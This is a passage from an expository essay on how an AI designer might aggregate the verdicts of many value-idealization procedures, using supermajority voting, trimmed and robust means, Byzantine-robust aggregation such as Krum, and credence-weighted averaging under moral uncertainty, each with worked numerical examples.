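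They also consider a rule for infinitely many perspectives, which accepts a claim if all but finitely many of them endorse it. This rule can ignore any lone outlier and still be closed under consequence. There could be infinitely many idealization procedures, since a designer can vary the length of reflection continuously. But no single procedure could change the result under this rule, and a dissenting 1% of an infinite set would normally be infinite too, so it would still block the claim.

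A supermajority rule also leaves questions open, like the 60% claim above. A designer may want a rule that always returns a complete and consistent set of answers. List and colleagues prove that such a rule must copy a single fixed procedure and ignore the rest if it also meets the conditions that single out unanimity, relaxed to allow some procedures to have no influence.

When there are fewer claims, the designer can sometimes avoid this by setting different thresholds for different claims, but the thresholds may be odd. Dietrich and List imagine a government judging whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to take action against it, and whether action is called for if it has them. The only thresholds that always give complete and consistent answers require every member to agree that the weapons exist, but only one member to support action. They call this "a questionable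 aggregation rule".

### Rankings that run in a circle

The same problem arises when the procedures rank options instead of approving claims. Suppose four procedures rank the philanthropist's projects as follows:

| Procedure | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital | Library | School | Park |
| 2 | Library | School | Park | Hospital |
| 3 | School | Park | Hospital | Library |
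| 4 | Park | Hospital | Library | School |

Three of the four procedures rank the hospital above the library, three rank the library above the school, three rank the school above the park, and three rank the park above the hospital. If an AI switched plans whenever 75% of the procedures preferred the change, it would cycle through the four plans forever. If it had to stop after a fixed number of comparisons, whoever set the order of the comparisons could determine which plan it ended on.

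In the 1970s Craven, and separately Ferejohn and Grether, showed that such cycles cannot occur if the number of votes required exceeds *n* − *n*/*k*, where *k* is now the number of options. Dietrich and List derive this condition from their own result, which has the same formula, using the fact that the largest minimal inconsistent set of rankings is a cycle through all the options. To rule out cycles, the required share of votes must be above 75% with four options and above 99% with a hundred.

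The results are more encouraging for groups whose members are fairly alike. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, accept that cycles are possible at any bar short of 100% if preferences are unrestricted. But they show that a 64% bar eliminates all cycles, however many options there are, if both each voter's preferences and the distribution of preferences across the population meet certain restrictions. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, weaken these conditions and show that the outcome the average voter likes best can't lose to any other under a 64% rule, even when the options differ in many respects at once.

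A simple case shows where a number like 64% could come from. Options are points on a map, with spending on health along one side and spending on schools along the other, and each voter prefers whichever option is nearer to their favourite point. One option sits at the average of all the favourite points and is compared with any rival. The voters who prefer the rival are those whose favourite points lie on the rival's side of a straight line halfway between the two options. If the favourite points are spread evenly over a region with no dents or holes, at most 5/9 of them, about 56%, can lie on that side. For *d* dimensions the maximum is 1 − (*d*/(*d* + 1))^*d*, which rises with *d* towards about 63.2%, so it stays below 64%.

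Applying this to idealization means treating procedures as voters and assuming that their endpoints are distributed in a similarly well-behaved way, which there is no particular reason to expect. An outlier procedure's endpoint is by definition far from the others, and those may form separate clumps. Suppose a third of the procedures arrive at maximizing happiness, a third at respecting rights and a third at preserving communities, with the three groups at the corners of a triangle. Wherever an option lies, some other option is nearer to two of the corners, so 67% prefer it, and a 64% rule has no stable outcome. The result also assumes a large, smoothly distributed population, not ten procedures, and many value claims, such as the claim that fish matter, don't look much like positions on a map.

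List and colleagues describe a simpler kind of order, in which the procedures can be lined up so that, for every claim, those that endorse it are all at one end. This might happen if the procedures differed only in how much weight they gave to strangers as against family. Even a simple majority then gives consistent results, because it follows the procedure in the middle. A threshold of nine out of ten also inherits the closure of the unanimity rule, because it accepts exactly what procedures 2 to 9 all endorse. This amounts to dropping the procedure at each end and requiring unanimity among the rest. List and colleagues regard this alignment as a very demanding condition once there is more than one source of disagreement. Idealization procedures can differ in reading order, debate format and the treatment of conflicting desires, among other things, so they are unlikely to fit on a single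 line.

### Ways to restore consistency

If the disagreement isn't orderly, a designer can try to avoid contradictions by having the procedures vote only on whole packages, each a complete and consistent set of answers. Two different packages can't both be right, so *k* is 2 and any bar above one half prevents contradictions. But few procedures will endorse the same package, because a single different answer keeps a procedure from supporting a package it otherwise agrees with. In the example of the philanthropist's five claims, each procedure has its own package, and no package gets more than 20%. If 95% of procedures give the same answer to each of 20 questions, and answers to different questions are independent, only about 36% will give that answer on all 20. This is the same calculation as for the outlier veto, with questions in place of procedures.

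One could instead use a rule that List and colleagues mention, which counts the claims on which a consistent package differs from each procedure's and picks the package with the lowest total. For the five claims, this gives a five-way tie among the procedures' own packages, each of which differs from the others on eight claims in total. Breaking the tie means picking one procedure, which combining them was meant to avoid. The rule also returns a package however much the procedures disagree, so it doesn't require a supermajority for any claim.

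Restricting the list of claims works well if the remaining claims are logically independent, like whether to protect whales and whether to tax inheritances. If every claim on the list were like this, *k* would be 2. But projects that draw on one budget are connected, as are judgments that rest on one principle, and deleting a claim does not remove the connection. If the philanthropist deletes "not all of A to D" from the list, the remaining four claims pass without contradiction, and she funds all four projects even though four of the five procedures reject that plan.

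The rule could also set a higher bar for some claims than for others. Under the general condition in Dietrich and List's paper, the dissent that the rule tolerates on each claim in a minimal inconsistent set must add up to less than 100%, and this must hold for every such set. With five claims and an 80% bar, the tolerated dissent is five times 20%, or 100%, which is just too high. Requiring unanimity for one of the claims lowers the total to 80% and removes the contradiction. In the example, whichever claim has to meet the higher bar fails and the other four pass. There may be a good reason to be strict about a particular claim, such as that acting on it would be irreversible. Without such a reason, the designer is simply choosing which project to drop.

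She could also take the claims in order of priority. The rule would put each claim to a vote unless the claims it had already accepted implied an answer, which it would then adopt. This guarantees consistency, but the order can decide the result. In the example of the five claims, whichever comes last is rejected. The results can also be odd, as in Dietrich and List's example of a government with three members. Two believe that the country has no weapons of mass destruction, two believe that the government should act if and only if the country has them, and two believe that it should act. If the government votes on the weapons first and the principle next, it concludes that it shouldn't act. If it votes first on whether to act and then on the principle, it concludes that the weapons exist.

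Dietrich and List prove that the order in which claims are decided is guaranteed not to affect the result only if the ordinary voting rule is already both consistent and closed. With a uniform bar and *k* of at least 3, that requires unanimity. A bar above 1 − 1/*k* still ensures that two orders never produce opposite answers, although a claim accepted under one may be left open under the other. The order in which a person reads can already lead procedures to different answers, and a priority rule adds a second order that can affect the result.

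The most natural priority is to vote on basic principles and deduce everything else from them. List and colleagues note that this gives consistent and closed results if the principles are logically independent. But a conclusion can be accepted with very little support. Suppose there are ten procedures and five principles, and a different pair of procedures rejects each principle. Each principle then has the support of eight procedures and meets an 80% threshold. If a policy follows only from all five principles together, the rule accepts it, although no procedure endorses all five and all ten may reject the policy.

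On the instrument reading, this could still be the right answer, because the procedures might be more reliable about principles than about policies. But the opposite might be true. In reflective equilibrium, judgments about cases can also correct principles, so procedures also differ in what they treat as basic. On the constitutive reading, it is hard to see how a policy that every procedure rejects could be what the person values on reflection.

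## Discarding the most extreme procedures

A supermajority rule counts approvals, so a score of 1 supports a proposal as much as a score of 6. Statisticians combining measurements usually want to use the magnitudes while limiting how much one outlier can distort the result. Their simplest methods discard the extreme values, or replace them with less extreme ones, before averaging.

From lowest to highest, the ten procedures' scores are −10, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6. There are four common ways to combine them:

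- The *mean* is the total divided by the number of scores, 30/10 = 3.
- The *trimmed mean* drops the same number of scores from each end and averages the rest. Dropping −10 and one of the 6s leaves eight scores with a total of 34, and 34/8 = 4.25.
- The *Winsorized mean* replaces each extreme score with the nearest one that remains. The −10 becomes 2 and the highest 6 becomes the other 6, so the result is 42/10 = 4.2.
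- The *median* is the middle score or, with an even number of scores, the average of the middle two. Here those are 4 and 5, so the median is 4.5.

In the severe variant, where the tenth score is −100, the mean falls to −6. The other three results stay the same.

### What trimming gains and loses

Under the plain mean, one procedure can control the result, and trimming prevents this. The other nine scores add up to 40, so a tenth score of −40 makes the average zero, and the right tenth score could produce any other average. Giving the tenth procedure less weight doesn't prevent this control if scores have no limit. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single faulty member can force any outcome on a weighted average in which every weight is non-zero.

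Trimming ignores how serious the objection is. The trimmed mean is 4.25 whether the tenth score is −10, −100 or minus a million. It would also be 4.25 if the tenth procedure mildly approved the proposal with a score of 1, so the rule does not even distinguish that approval from rejection. Winsorizing keeps the tenth procedure in the count but changes its score to 2, which turns its rejection into mild approval. Both methods do little harm if the tenth procedure was faulty, but if it was right, they discard the most important score.

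Trimming also depends on a common scale, perhaps more than it seems to. If one procedure uses numbers ten times as large as the others do, its score will usually be the highest or lowest, and the rule will discard it on almost every proposal. The median depends less on a common scale. It is positive whenever more than half of the procedures approve, so a designer who looks only at its sign is close to taking a majority vote.

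Trimming can also produce the same contradictions as supermajority rules. With ten procedures, dropping the lowest score and requiring all the others to be positive is the same as requiring nine approvals out of ten. Each of the philanthropist's five claims has four approvals and one rejection. If approvals count as 1 and rejections as −1, dropping the highest and lowest scores leaves three approvals for each claim, so all five pass even though they are inconsistent with one another.

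### How many bad procedures a rule can survive

The *breakdown point* of a rule is the smallest share of bad scores that can push its result beyond any limit. *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* (Zuo, 2006) gives it as 1/*n* for the mean of *n* scores. For a trimmed mean that drops *t* scores at each end, it is (*t* + 1)/*n*. With ten procedures and one score dropped at each end, two bad scores are therefore enough to push the trimmed mean beyond any limit. If a second −100 replaces the score of 2 in the severe variant, the rule discards only one of them, and the trimmed mean falls to −8.5.

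The table shows what happens as more scores of −100 replace the lowest remaining ones.

| Scores of −100 | Mean | One dropped at each end | Two dropped at each end | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.0 | 4.25 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | −16.2 | −8.5 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | −26.5 | −21.4 | −12.8 | 4.5 |
| 4 | −36.9 | −34.4 | −30.2 | 4.5 |
| 5 | −47.3 | −47.4 | −47.5 | −47.5 |

With ten scores, four bad ones cannot move the median arbitrarily far, but five can. According to Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, no rule for locating the centre tolerates more bad scores if adding a constant to every score shifts its result by that constant. Some statisticians define the breakdown point as the largest share of bad scores a rule can tolerate, rather than the smallest share that breaks it, which is why *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019)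 gives the median's breakdown point for ten values as 0.4, not 0.5.

For idealization, the number of bad procedures is uncertain. If the designer lists the tenth procedure twice in the severe variant, there are eleven scores, two of them −100, and the trimmed mean drops from 4.25 to about −7.3, even though only the list has changed. Listing two debates that differ only in the seating plan would have much the same effect. Anyone who trims therefore has to decide when two procedures are different enough to count separately, which the unanimity rule doesn't require.

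The breakdown point also matters less if scores have limits. Suppose scores must lie between −10 and 10, and bad procedures return −10. The plain mean in the example then stays positive until there are four bad scores, and dropping one or two scores at each end does no better. The median stays positive until there are five. A cap on scores can therefore give much of the protection that trimming gives, but the designer has to choose the cap, and it too makes a catastrophe look like an ordinary strong objection.

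### Verdicts that do not lie on a line

So far each verdict has been a single number, but a procedure might return a whole outlook, covering how much animals matter, when liberty should yield to welfare, and so on. There is then no obvious highest or lowest verdict to discard because, as Zuo puts it, there is "no natural order principle in high dimensions".

The obvious workaround, trimming each part of the outlook separately, can miss a verdict that is odd as a whole without being extreme in any part. Suppose ten procedures recommend spending levels for health and schools. Nine recommend roughly equal amounts for both, ranging from 1 to 9, and the tenth recommends 8 for health and 2 for schools. Dropping the highest and lowest figures for each service removes the 1s and 9s but keeps the tenth procedure's recommendation.

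The combined result can also be one that no procedure would allow. If one procedure has a philanthropist give all her money to a hospital, another to a library and a third to a school, the median amount for each project is zero, so the rule has her fund nothing.

Another approach is to choose the most central score, the one with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that this works against one faulty member but not against two. Suppose eight procedures return 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3, a ninth returns −7, and a tenth returns −100. The −100 lowers the average of all ten to −6.9, and the score nearest the average always has the smallest total squared distance. The rule therefore picks −7, although eight of the ten procedures approve.

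Blanchard and colleagues work on distributed learning, in which many computers train one model together. Each computer uses its own share of the data to propose an adjustment, which is a long list of numbers, and a central server combines the proposals. Some computers may be *Byzantine*, meaning that they can return anything, including proposals coordinated to mislead the server. The rule that Blanchard and colleagues suggest, *Krum*, ignores distant proposals when it scores a candidate:

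1. Choose *f*, the largest number of faulty members the rule should tolerate.
2. For each of the *n* proposals, add up the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours.
3. Pick the proposal with the smallest total.

With ten procedures and *f* = 2, Krum compares each verdict with its six nearest neighbours. In the example, each 5 has a total of 4, while −7 has a total of 774, so Krum picks 5. Its guarantee holds only if *n* is at least 2*f* + 3, a condition that *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) still gives. With ten procedures, the guarantee therefore covers at most three faulty ones.

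Zuo's method treats verdicts as points and orders them from the centre outward by their *depth*. In each direction, it measures how far a point lies from the median, relative to the typical spread in that direction. The largest of these relative distances determines the point's depth, and the rule trims the shallowest points. This would exclude the procedure that assigned 8 to health and 2 to schools, because the difference between its two amounts stands out.

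Depth needs many more verdicts than there are dimensions. By Zuo's formula, which assumes the verdicts don't line up in special ways, the breakdown point for ten verdicts is 4/10 in two dimensions but only 1/10 in nine, which is no better than the plain mean. A value system surely has more than nine dimensions. Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, found a similar limit for several methods that reject apparent outliers and average the rest. These methods have breakdown points of at most 1/(*d* + 1) in *d* dimensions.

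Extra dimensions cause trouble, as Davies and Gather show with three points at the corners of a triangle. Any rule whose result doesn't depend on the choice of axes must, by symmetry, return the triangle's centre. If one corner moves away, the result has to move with it, however far the corner goes. When three procedures arrive at happiness, rights and community, and all three are equally far apart, there is no outlier to trim.

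### Distance between value systems

All of these methods need some measure of how far apart value systems are. Krum needs the distances themselves. Depth requires less, because stretching an axis doesn't change how it ranks the verdicts, but someone still has to choose the axes along which it measures how extreme each verdict is.

Suppose a designer runs ten procedures on the same hundred questions. One differs from the rest on twelve points of etiquette, and another differs only on whether animal suffering matters. If she counts disagreements, the first is the outlier. If she considers how differently a person would have to live, the second is. To decide which one to discard, she has to judge which differences matter most, but she was using the procedures partly to settle that question.

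She could use the procedures themselves to measure the distances, but a procedure that gives weight to animals would make the gap on that question very large, and one that doesn't would make it close to zero. Or she could try several measures and trim only procedures that are outliers on all of them. This is more cautious, but it amounts to a unanimity rule for measures of distance, so a single odd measure could keep any procedure from being trimmed.

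Statisticians have a milder version of this problem. Davies and Gather point out that even the breakdown point depends on how one measures the difference between two sets of data, and that no choice of measure is canonical. One standard measure of spread has a breakdown point of 1/4 under one choice and 1/2 under another. In statistics this choice affects how one describes a rule's reliability, but in idealization it can decide which procedures' verdicts count.

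### Guarantees from distributed learning

Distributed learning has the most exact results on how many faulty members a rule can tolerate. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) measure a rule's error against the average of the honest members' proposals. They show that a rule can keep this error within a fixed multiple of the honest members' variance only if fewer than half of the members are faulty. Even then, with *f* faulty members out of *n*, the worst-case squared error is at least *f*/(*n* − 2*f*) times that variance. For ten members, the factor is 1/8 with one faulty member and 2 with four.

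Those are limits for the best possible rule. For Krum with ten members and two faulty ones, the factor is bounded between 1 and about 7.8. Averaging the eight most central proposals, instead of picking one, lowers the upper bound to about 4.4. But these figures all multiply the variance among the honest members, so the guarantee is much weaker when those members disagree widely.

Honest disagreement causes other problems too. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) describes an odd number of honest members who alternately hold −1 and +1. Their average is close to zero, but Krum and the median return whichever of the two values has one more member. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), researchers trained models to recognize handwritten digits from data in which two of the ten digits were far more common than the rest. With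 existing robust rules, the models learned only those two, because the rules treated information about the rare digits as outliers.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) show in *Robust Distributed Learning* that when members hold different data, the share of faulty members that any rule can tolerate also falls below one half. Engineers can reduce the differences by mixing neighbouring proposals before combining them, but *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that this can lower the breakdown point further. Idealization procedures seem more like members with different data than members with similar data. A designer includes several because they reflect in different ways, so she should expect sound ones to disagree.

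The comparison is weakest over what counts as a fault. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest computers all estimate the same true adjustment, with random errors. On the instrument reading, idealization procedures might similarly estimate the truth about value, although their errors are unlikely to be independent. On the constitutive reading, there is no such truth for them to estimate, so a theorem about staying close to it does not apply.

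### Trimmed forecasts

Jose and Winkler (2008), in *Simple robust averages of forecasts*, used real data to compare trimmed and Winsorized means of several forecasts with the plain mean. Both were slightly more accurate on these data and reduced the risk of large errors. Trimming 10–30% of the forecasts or Winsorizing 15–45% seemed to work well, and the results favoured more trimming or Winsorizing when the forecasts varied more. Dropping the highest and lowest of ten procedures would trim 20%, near the middle of the range for trimming.

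Later studies support the claim about large errors. *Why do some combinations perform better than others?* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2020) combined nine forecasting methods from the M4 competition, a large public contest. A trimmed mean of all nine had a lower risk of a bad forecast than either their simple mean or the best combination entered in the contest. So did a trimmed mean of the methods that remained after removing those with low accuracy or highly correlated errors.

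How much to trim, and whether to trim at all, depends on the data. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) combines 90 forecasts of how large rare stock market losses might be, and re-optimizes the amount of trimming for each forecast date. For two of its trimmed means, the best amount was so small that the results closely matched the simple average.

*Another look at forecast trimming for combinations* (2022) tests trimming that removes whole methods from the pool instead of extreme values. Selecting methods for accuracy reduced the average error on the M4 data from 1.656 to 1.518, but slightly increased it on data from the earlier M3 competition, from 1.382 to 1.396. Selecting for diversity alone increased the error on both, to 2.266 on M4.

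All of this research depends on being able to check answers against the truth. Forecasters wait to see what happens, and engineers test a trained model on images whose labels they know. These checks allowed Jose and Winkler to recommend a range for trimming, and the later studies to tell when trimming was unnecessary. Nobody can compare the output of an idealization procedure with the correct values, so a designer cannot find the right fraction to trim this way. On the instrument reading, the forecasting results still give some reason to expect that moderate trimming would prevent large errors, provided that procedures go wrong in roughly the way forecasts do. The advice to trim more when forecasts vary more is harder to apply, because wide disagreement about values may be a sign that the question is open.

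### Odd verdicts and faulty procedures

Trimming excludes a procedure's verdict for being too far from the others. A designer can also exclude a procedure because of how it was run, for example if an interviewer hid half of the evidence from the person reflecting, or if the simulation crashed halfway.

As with removals under the unanimity rule, the designer should have a reason for discarding a procedure that would still apply if it had agreed with the others. The interviewer's dishonesty is such a reason, but an odd verdict isn't. Trimming discards procedures because their verdicts are extreme, so it keeps manipulated procedures that happen to agree with the rest and discards sound ones that don't.

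This matters because people will treat the remaining agreement as support for the proposal. The ten original scores range from −10 to 6, while the eight left after trimming range from 2 to 6. Those eight look much more united, but only because the rule removed a procedure that disagreed with the rest.

An unusual verdict can still be evidence of a fault. Suppose 5% of procedures are broken, and half of the broken ones return very unusual verdicts. If only 1% of sound procedures do so, a very unusual verdict has about a 72% chance of coming from a broken procedure. If 5% of sound procedures do so, perhaps because careful reflection sometimes leads to strange conclusions, the chance is about 34%. Nobody knows which figure is closer for idealization. On the constitutive reading, an unusual verdict from a sound procedure isn't an error, so its unusualness can at most suggest that something went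 wrong in running the procedure.

An odd verdict is probably best treated as a reason to inspect the procedure that produced it. The designer would have to inspect the procedures that agree just as carefully, or at least a random sample of them. If she inspects only the dissenters, she will find faults only in them, and the effect will be much the same as trimming.

Inspection won't always reveal which procedures are faulty. Blanchard and colleagues note that the server could give a Byzantine computer zero weight only if it could detect which computer was faulty. A record of a thousand years of simulated reflection might be too long for anyone to check, and people disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, such as whether it is manipulation to play someone moving music while she thinks about war. Where the designer cannot inspect a procedure, trimming may be her only protection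 against an extreme score, though it will also remove sound procedures and she won't be able to tell how often.

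## Weighting procedures by credence

Credence weights depend on how much the designer trusts each procedure. If she sets them before seeing any verdicts, a procedure doesn't lose influence merely because its verdict differs from the others. Trimming, by contrast, excludes only verdicts that turn out to be extreme.

### What the credence is about

On the instrument reading, the credence is the probability that the procedure tracks the truth about value. The designer can choose a figure for ordinary reasons. She might trust a debate less if its verdict changes whenever the copies speak in a different order, and she should lower her credence if she finds a bug in the simulation.

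She could have either of two probabilities in mind. The first is a procedure's *reliability*, the chance that it answers a yes-or-no question correctly. Ten procedures can each be 90% reliable, since all of them can be right at once. The second is the probability that one procedure's scores are correct and its rivals' are not. These probabilities can't add up to more than 100% across the procedures. Theorems about voting use reliabilities. Work on moral uncertainty, which is about how to act when one doesn't know which moral theory is true, divides 100% among rival theories.

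Some philosophers doubt that moral claims can have such probabilities. A basic moral claim, if true, is presumably true necessarily, so it is unclear what a 35% chance of utilitarianism would be. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, prefers "epistemic" probabilities, which don't depend on how confident anyone is. If simpler theories are more likely to be true, for example, and well-being is one of the things that matter, then utilitarianism is more probable, though not proven. The easiest alternative is to treat the figure as a measure of someone's confidence, but Sepielli finds this inadequate because confidence can be groundless. A Nazi's certainty about his moral views doesn't excuse what he does. A designer who agrees with Sepielli has to defend a procedure's weight by giving grounds for trusting the procedure, not just by saying that she trusts it.

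On the constitutive reading, there is no independent truth to track, so a weight can only express how much authority the designer grants a procedure. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discuss a related difficulty for non-cognitivists, who think moral judgments are more like desires than beliefs. The philosopher James Lenman suggested that when a person wonders whether an act is wrong, she is wondering whether an improved version of herself would disapprove of it. MacAskill and colleagues object that this accounts for doubts about what the improved self would think, but not for doubts about whether the improved self's disapproval is a sign that the act is wrong.

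Someone who accepts the constitutive reading has much the same problem. She can be unsure what a thousand years of reflection would lead her to value, and she can estimate the chance that a one-week simulation predicts it correctly. But if solitary reflection and debate have equal standing, there is no fact about which one is the right procedure, so it makes no sense for her to be 60% confident that it is debate. She can still choose to give debate 60% of the authority, but that weight would not be a credence.

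If a weight is a probability, it should change with the evidence, and a verdict with more weight behind it may be more likely to be right. If it is a grant of authority, it justifies giving a procedure influence but isn't evidence that the procedure is accurate. It also shouldn't vary with how the designer happens to feel about the procedure, or it would face an objection similar to one against Michael Ridge's account of moral certainty. Ridge, another non-cognitivist, proposed that a person's moral certainty depends partly on how strong one of her desires is compared with the rest. MacAskill and colleagues point out that falling in love would then make her less certain about morality.

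### Three ways to use the weights

A *weighted vote* adds up the weights of the procedures that endorse a claim and accepts the claim if the total reaches a set bar. In the ten-procedure example, if the dissenting procedure has a weight of 0.05 and the other nine share the remaining 0.95, the proposal's support rises from 90% to 95%. As with unweighted voting, contradictions are impossible if the bar is above 1 − 1/*k*, where *k* is the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set. The proof is the same, with weights in place of head counts.

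Below that bar, unequal weights sometimes remove a contradiction. Five procedures each rejected a different one of the philanthropist's five claims, so all five claims passed with 80% support. If the procedure that rejects the hospital claim has a weight of 24% and the others have 19% each, support for the hospital claim falls to 76% and support for each of the other four rises to 81%. The hospital claim now fails because the most trusted procedure rejects it, and the four remaining claims are consistent.

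A *weighted average* multiplies each score by its procedure's weight and adds the results. The nine approving scores average about 4.44. With a weight of 0.05 on the dissenting procedure, the weighted average is 0.95 × 4.44 − 0.05 × 10, or about 3.7. In the severe variant, where the dissenting score is −100, the weighted average is about −0.8.

| Weight of the dissenting procedure | Average if it scores −10 | Average if it scores −100 |
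|---|---|---|
| 10% (all equal) | 3.0 | −6.0 |
| 5% | 3.7 | −0.8 |
| 4.3% | 3.8 | about 0 |
| 1% | 4.3 | 3.4 |

In the severe variant, the sign changes at a weight of about 4.3%. The decision therefore depends on whether a procedure gets 4% or 5%, a choice that a designer probably couldn't justify.

If the procedures report probabilities that the proposal is good, a *linear pool* takes their weighted average. *Geometric pooling* converts each probability *p* to the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), raises them to the power of the procedure's weight, and multiplies the results. Suppose nine procedures report 90% and the tenth, with a weight of 0.05, reports 1%. Linear pooling gives about 86% and geometric pooling about 87%. If the tenth reports one in a million, the linear pool hardly changes but the geometric pool falls to 80%. If it reports zero, the linear pool is still about 86%, but the geometric pool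 is zero because one of the factors is zero.

Geometric pooling therefore restores a full veto to any procedure that reports a probability of zero, however small its weight. It also lets a procedure that reports 100% force acceptance, which the unanimity rule never does. If one procedure reports zero and another 100%, the pooled probability is undefined. A designer could forbid both extremes, but the result would then depend on how close to them she lets reports come. In this example, the tenth procedure would need to report less than about one in 10¹⁸ to bring the pooled probability below 50%, so a minimum of one in a million would remove its veto.

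### The best weights for independent judges

For yes-or-no questions, the best weight for each judge can be calculated exactly, at least on the instrument reading. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Nitzan and Paroush (1982) looked for the best way to combine the judgments of people who share a goal but differ in their ability to see how to reach it, such as the heads of a firm's departments. As *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* summarizes it, the solution is a weighted majority vote in which a judge with reliability *p* has a weight proportional to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

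The formula follows if a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone judges it, each judge is equally reliable about true and false claims, and the judges err independently.

1. A judge approves a true claim with probability *p* and a false one with probability 1 − *p*, so her approval multiplies the odds that the claim is true by *p*/(1 − *p*). Her rejection divides them by the same amount.
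2. Because errors are independent, the effects of several judgments multiply.
3. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The claim is more likely true than false when the judges who approve have the larger total of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

A judge with a reliability of 0.9 multiplies the odds by 9. A judge with a reliability of 0.6 multiplies them by only 1.5, and five such judges together multiply them by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The more reliable judge therefore outweighs five of the others, but not six. If a designer used the reliabilities as weights, the five would win by 3.0 to 0.9. An equal vote among the five and the more reliable judge, with ties settled by a coin toss, would be right about 77% of the time, while following the more reliable judge alone would be right 90% of the time.

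A judge with a reliability of 0.5 gets no weight, and one with a reliability below 0.5 gets a negative weight, so her approval counts against a claim. A judge who is always right gets infinite weight. In the ten-procedure example, if the nine approving procedures each have a reliability of 0.6, the dissenting one should prevail only if its reliability is above about 97.5%.

The best rule changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* relates the best rule to the judges' abilities and the decision maker's preferences and biases, and finds that this rule is sometimes a qualified majority. For ten procedures with a reliability of 0.6, nine approvals and one rejection multiply the odds by 1.5⁸, or about 26, while eight approvals and two rejections multiply them by 1.5⁶, or about 11. So if a wrongful override is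 20 times as bad as a wrongful block, the best bar is nine out of ten. With reliabilities of 0.95, six approvals would be enough. This reasoning can justify supermajority bars, which otherwise lack a justification, but only for someone who can supply the reliabilities and the ratio of harms.

A designer can at best guess how reliable each idealization procedure is. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) considers judges whose abilities are only partly known. Under some assumptions about how ability is distributed, following the single best judge is optimal much more often than simple majority rule, especially on large panels. Both this result and the formula depend on independent errors, so the formula gives too much weight to procedures that share their mistakes. The theorem defines a good weight as one that makes the group correct more often, so it doesn't apply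 on the constitutive reading.

### How large stakes let an outlier back in

The log-odds formula uses only approvals and rejections. A weighted average also uses the size of each score, so a procedure with a small weight can still veto, but only with a more negative score. In the ten-procedure example, a dissenting procedure with a weight of 5% makes the average negative if its score is below about −84. At a weight of 1%, the score must be below −440, and at 0.1%, below −4,440.

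Philosophers writing about moral uncertainty usually call the weighted average *maximizing expected choiceworthiness*. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a moral theory, and the weights are the probabilities of the theories. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025) gives the example of a lottery winner who thinks it 60% likely that she should favour her family and 40% likely that she should do the most good, whoever benefits. On the first view, giving to her family scores 60 and giving to a malaria charity scores 40. On the second, her family scores 10 and the charity 1,000. The charity's expected score is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 424, and her family's is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40, so by this rule she should give to the charity even though she thinks it is probably the worse choice.

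That may be sensible. People wear seat belts even though they don't expect to crash. But Makins points out that the same sensitivity to stakes lets a theory determine someone's decisions even when she is almost sure it is false, provided that its scores are large enough. He calls this "swamping".

Infinite scores make the problem worse. In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does slight harm. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, and the lie scores 9.99 on that theory. He has a 1% credence in an absolutist theory that permits no lies. If the lie scores minus infinity on the absolutist theory, its weighted average is also minus infinity, so Doug may not tell it. This would be true even if his credence in the absolutist theory were one in a billion.

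Doug can't reasonably solve this by setting his credence in absolutism to zero, because some evidence should be able to change his mind. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that he would have reason to take absolutism seriously if all his intellectual peers came to accept it after long reflection. An idealization procedure might produce a similar finding. He should also have some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. Telling the lie then has some chance of being infinitely bad and some chance of being infinitely good, so its expected score is undefined.

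MacAskill and colleagues reply that the problem also arises in ordinary decisions, where a small chance of an infinitely good heaven causes the same trouble. They expect whatever works there to work for moral uncertainty too. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the problem refutes weighting by credence, but it is less help to a designer who has to build something before decision theorists agree on a solution.

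### Whether the scores share a scale

Weighting the scores doesn't put them on a common scale, which averaging needs. Suppose the dissenting procedure in the original example had used units one tenth the size. It would rank the options in the same order, with gaps in the same proportions, but its −10 would become −100, and the weighted average would fall from 3.7 to −0.8. The mild and severe variants could therefore be the same procedure in different units.

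Makins distinguishes two reasons why scores from different moral theories might not be comparable. First, the theories may measure different things, such as duties to God and well-being, with no third theory to convert between them. Second, even theories that measure the same thing usually don't fix a unit, because multiplying all of a theory's scores by a positive number doesn't change what the theory implies.

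If the units of two theories are set using a case on which the theories agree, the exchange rate can depend on which case is chosen. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years of life each. Utilitarians count the years equally, while prioritarians care more about those who have had less, for example by valuing a life at the square root of its length. Both say that saving two women of the same age is twice as good as saving one. If the women are 16, saving one is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on the utilitarian scale and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian scale, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If they are 64, the figures are 9 and about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals between 16 and 17 utilitarian ones.

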